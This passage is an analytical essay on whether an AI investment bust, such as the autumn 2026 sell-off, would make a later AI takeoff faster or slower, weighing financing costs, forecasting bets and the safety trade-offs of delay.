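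People are still paying attention to AI after the sell-off of autumn 2026, though that attention may be hostile. A market analyst quoted in Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'* took the American midterm elections, with their many local ballot measures to restrict data centres, as a sign that voters dislike AI.

But attention could fade in a longer bust. Some people who worry about AI risk expect a burst bubble to convince the public that AGI is impossible rather than inevitable, and to discredit anyone who had predicted it soon. Politicians who wanted the industry to recover might then relax rules written during the boom, just before those rules became useful.

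Slow takeoff also requires economic transformation, not just awareness. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in a little over $100 billion a year, or about 0.1% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. That understates AI's contribution, since other companies sell it too and customers probably get more value from it than they pay for. But even if businesses spent the bust putting existing models to work and AI's contribution reached ten times these two companies' revenue, it would be only about 1% of output. Continued use is therefore a good reason to expect that a later jump would not come as a complete surprise, but a weaker reason to expect the economy to have changed much beforehand.

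### A bust as evidence about AI

A bust might also mean that AI was earning less than investors had hoped. Transformative AI would then probably be further away than it had seemed, giving the economy more time to adjust. To be consistent, anyone who expected it sooner because investors were enthusiastic should expect it later when investors leave.

How much to lengthen them depends on why investors left. Suppose an observer gives even odds that AI will disappoint its customers. If it will, the chance of a bust is 60%. If it won't, there is still a 30% chance of one because of interest rates or debt. After a bust, the observer should put the chance of disappointment at 0.30/0.45, or about 67%. If the observer also learned that customers had kept buying more while lenders withdrew, the figure should move back towards 50% or below it. (These numbers are invented.)

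So far, the events of autumn 2026 look more like a financing problem. Croucher sees the sell-off as investors' judgment on how companies finance AI, at a time when ten-year US government bonds yield nearly 5% and the Federal Reserve is still raising rates. Reuters reports in *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* that the cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave reached a record in late November. That week Dell, which makes AI servers, raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts for the third time that year, but its shares fell. Its rival HPE also raised its revenue forecast, and its shares fell 16.3% in a day.

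If spending collapsed next year under these conditions, that would be fairly weak evidence against the technology. It would still be some evidence, because one reason lenders charge more is that they doubt a borrower's data centres will earn enough. When credit pays for the product, it is hard to tell whether spending fell because credit was short or because the product disappointed.

A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* argues that if AI has disappointed people, its weak economic effect should lead them to expect gradual progress with few economic consequences, not a sudden jump. Christiano's test would fit this case poorly, because AI might improve steadily for decades without output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. The takeoff would then count as fast, even though nobody who followed the models was surprised.

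A later takeoff could still be sudden. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue for a singularity that was both late and smooth, because cheap hardware accumulates while people wait for the idea that makes AI work. A bust would weaken his argument somewhat by slowing the improvement of chips, but after a long delay, whoever made AI work could still have plenty of cheap computing power to use.

### Investors who see a bargain

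Large unused gains are also an opportunity to make money. If chips and algorithms improved as fast during a bust as before it, the cost of matching the boom's best model would fall by about three-quarters every year. Someone would probably notice, raise money early and use part of the gain before the rest of the industry recovered.

Investors who believe in AI tend to own AI shares, so a crash may leave many of the people most likely to recognise a bargain without the money to buy it. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell 14% in a day in late November on fears that OpenAI would struggle to raise funds. SoftBank had lost more than 40% of its value over the year. Borrowing would also have been expensive for CoreWeave, whose bonds due in 2031 were yielding almost 18%.

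Expensive credit would do much more to stop large training runs than small ones. In the most favourable case, matching a $1 billion model two years into the bust would cost $66 million. At 18% interest, borrowing that much would cost about $12 million a year, which a start-up with a good plan could probably cover by selling shares. Interest on a new $1 billion run would be $180 million a year, and lenders might refuse to fund it at any interest rate.

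Investors who have the money might also choose to wait. If the same model will cost three-quarters less next year, waiting saves far more than the interest on the money. That was true during the boom too, but then each company had to spend or fall behind its rivals. With most rivals gone, a survivor could wait with less risk of falling behind.

On balance, the reply is good as long as some rich company keeps competing. If only one did, it would have less reason to hurry, and if none did, the bargain could go unused for years.

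### If the jump comes from a new idea

For people who expect the decisive jump to come from a new idea, the boom was never strong evidence of a slow takeoff, so a bust removes little evidence for one. One of them argued in 2023 that today's language models are good at recombining concepts people have already written down, but are not an early form of AGI. AGI, on this view, would invent new concepts and correct its own mistakes, and would keep doing so without going astray. Someone who thinks this can expect chatbots to earn as much as the internet does and then level off, and still expect the singularity less than two years after researchers widely learn how to build AGI.

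This group also objects to Christiano's claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields, because the claim depends on how a field is defined. Many people were working on balloons and airships when the Wright brothers flew, but few were working on powered aeroplanes. If a small team reaches transformative AI with an unknown "technology X", a defender of slow takeoff could say afterwards that the field of technology X had been uncrowded.

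The usual argument for slow takeoff is that new technologies start out worse than the ones they replace. In an important field, people notice a promising technology and invest heavily in it well before it overtakes the old one, so outsiders can see the gap closing. Digital computers and deep learning arguably followed this pattern.

A bust matters in this dispute mostly because it removes part of the case for slow takeoff. A new method might stay in a small laboratory because nobody could pay to scale it up. When the money came back, developers could take the method in a few steps from a small demonstration to the largest training run they could afford, using cheaper chips than were available during the boom.

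An investment bust would matter less to those who expect AI to speed up its own development without more chips. They think progress would accelerate once AI became good enough at research, whatever investors did. A bust might delay that point. But if Whitfill and colleagues are right that experiments limit progress, the acceleration would still require new money.

### Has anything tested slow takeoff yet?

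Eliezer Yudkowsky once drew a chart of intelligence that put a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. In 2025 he agreed that he had underestimated the distance between them, though he noted that AI had crossed it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said the chart was the most obvious way Yudkowsky and his allies had been badly wrong about AI, and that they had never publicly reckoned with the mistake.

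The first respondent replied that the chart concerned how much more intelligent than people a machine could be, and that the past few years had shown little about that. Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told him that he needn't take anything back, because the mistake about timing was real. The first respondent added that world output has not come close to doubling in four years. By Christiano's test, takeoff hasn't started, so nobody has had much chance to see whether it is slow.

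Someone else thought takeoff had started, because AI already speeds up programming and mathematics, though unevenly, which the old models of takeoff didn't allow for. The respondent didn't think this supported Christiano, who had expected very powerful AI to produce something like 50% economic growth before incredibly powerful AI arrived. If takeoff is under way while the economy still looks this ordinary, Christiano would call it fast.

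Defenders of slow takeoff have a better argument from revenue. In 2023 one of them proposed treating the fast view as a forecast that AI's yearly revenue before takeoff could end up anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six orders of magnitude in that range. On that forecast, revenue had a two-thirds chance of reaching $1 billion a year without a takeoff. On the slow view this was almost certain, so reaching $1 billion favours slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, roughly the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the factor is 3, enough to raise the probability of slow takeoff from 50% to 75%. If the range extended to $100 trillion, that last factor would be about 2.3.

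A critic replied that the fast-takeoff view makes no forecast about AI revenue, and that this is no more a flaw than the law of conservation of energy not predicting the half-life of tritium. The critic added that $1 billion of AI revenue was never in doubt, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. This reply accounts for $1 billion of revenue better than it would account for $100 billion. Anyone who believes that weaker AI will not transform the economy has to expect its revenue to stop growing at some point, and each tenfold increase leaves less room for that belief to be true.

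Like the track record on investment, this evidence would survive a bust. But investment and revenue rose together, so one shouldn't multiply the two factors as if they were independent.

Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, lost his only concrete bet with Yudkowsky. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano said beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors shape progress more than the smooth scaling of models does. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano accepted the result.

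This result shifts the odds toward Yudkowsky's view by a factor of two, perhaps less. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that both systems solved the same five of the six problems, which were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Both failed on the sixth, which was much harder than anything AI had solved. A bust raises the questions of whether progress is continuous in crowded fields and how much people invest before AI becomes transformative. Christiano had warned that the bet had little bearing on either question, because few people had worked on proving theorems.

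In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen says he would like people to rely less on the concepts of "fast" and "slow" takeoff because he finds them very unclear. He has a point, since the same few years of progress support slow takeoff when judged by revenue and smoothness, but fast takeoff when judged by how little the economy has changed as capability has risen.

### When the bust strikes

A bust in 2018 would have come when AI was still very far from being able to do most human work. Training computation grew about fourfold a year for much of the past decade and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grew roughly 12-fold a year, or 8.6 orders of magnitude over eight years. The largest jump in the earlier example, 231-fold, is about 2.4 orders of magnitude. It would have covered little more than a quarter of the distance from the models of 2018 to those of 2026, which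 still can't do most human work.

A bust now would begin closer to the end of takeoff, though how close is hard to tell. AI systems already do part of the programming in AI research, and that part appears to be growing, based on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's Codex project. But programming is only one step in research, so it is unclear whether AI can yet do 20% of AI research, or of other cognitive work, which is the point where Davidson's takeoff begins.

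If only a tenfold gap in effective compute remained when a bust began, the fivefold jump from the most cautious case would close 70% of it on a log scale, and the 24-fold jump would close all of it. A bust could then be dangerous with much less improvement in chips and algorithms.

In his reply about slow takeoff, Christiano considered what would happen if developers put half of all AI labour into AI research. Progress would speed up noticeably once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. AI might therefore do most AI research while still having little effect on world output, and a jump at that stage would count as a fast takeoff.

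The flat years of a bust also affect the result of Christiano's test. Suppose again that people produce 100 units, and that AI output has grown to 33 when a bust holds it there for four years. Developers then catch up, raising AI output to 300 in a single year. Total output triples from 133 to 400 after four years without growth, so takeoff is fast. Had AI output reached 100 before the bust, the economy would already have had its four-year doubling, and takeoff would have counted as slow whatever came later. AI output is now far below both levels. If it began at 0.1% of the world economy and tripled every year, it would take more than five years to reach a third of what people produce.

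If superintelligence is otherwise only a few years away, a bust could make takeoff slower. At AI's current rate of improvement, weaker systems may not have time to double the economy before the strongest ones arrive, in which case takeoff would be fast even without a bust. One forecaster thinks recent progress has made this more likely. If a bust delayed stronger models by a few years, companies would have time to reorganise around today's models.

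That benefit depends on how useful the models are when progress stops. Current models could change much office work, but probably not enough to double world output in four years. The worst time for a bust would be somewhat later, when AI can do most AI research but has not yet spread through the economy. Laboratories would then have the strongest reasons to keep going, and their AI researchers could use many improvements as they found them. A bust at that stage would therefore be less likely and harder to sustain.

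### Delay followed by speed

If a four-year bust were followed by the 231-fold jump, there would be four years of the old models instead of 2.2 years of increasingly capable ones, and the final system would arrive 1.8 years later than it would have without the bust.

People who prefer steady progress would rather have the 2.2 years. Each new model gives researchers a chance to find faults they could not have found in a weaker one. Early failures are likely to be smaller than later ones and may resemble them closely enough to serve as warnings. Regulators can adjust rules as they go, and companies get used to supervising slightly more capable AI with each model. After a jump, they would have to deal with several generations of new abilities in one model, possibly with fewer experienced staff.

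People who prefer the delay can answer that safety researchers still have much to learn from existing models. A four-year bust would give them time to study systems that stayed the same, and chips would be cheap. Governments work slowly, and some would use the time to write better rules. The delay also looks better as the jump gets smaller. A fivefold jump equals about eight months of progress at the boom's pace, so the bust would delay the final system by about 3.3 years. That much extra time to prepare would be well worth so small a jump.

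The delay seems better if people use the time, since a fivefold or 24-fold jump is more plausible than a 231-fold one. But safety research would be harder to fund during a bust. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would have less to give, and a laboratory running out of money would have reason to cut research that brings in no revenue.
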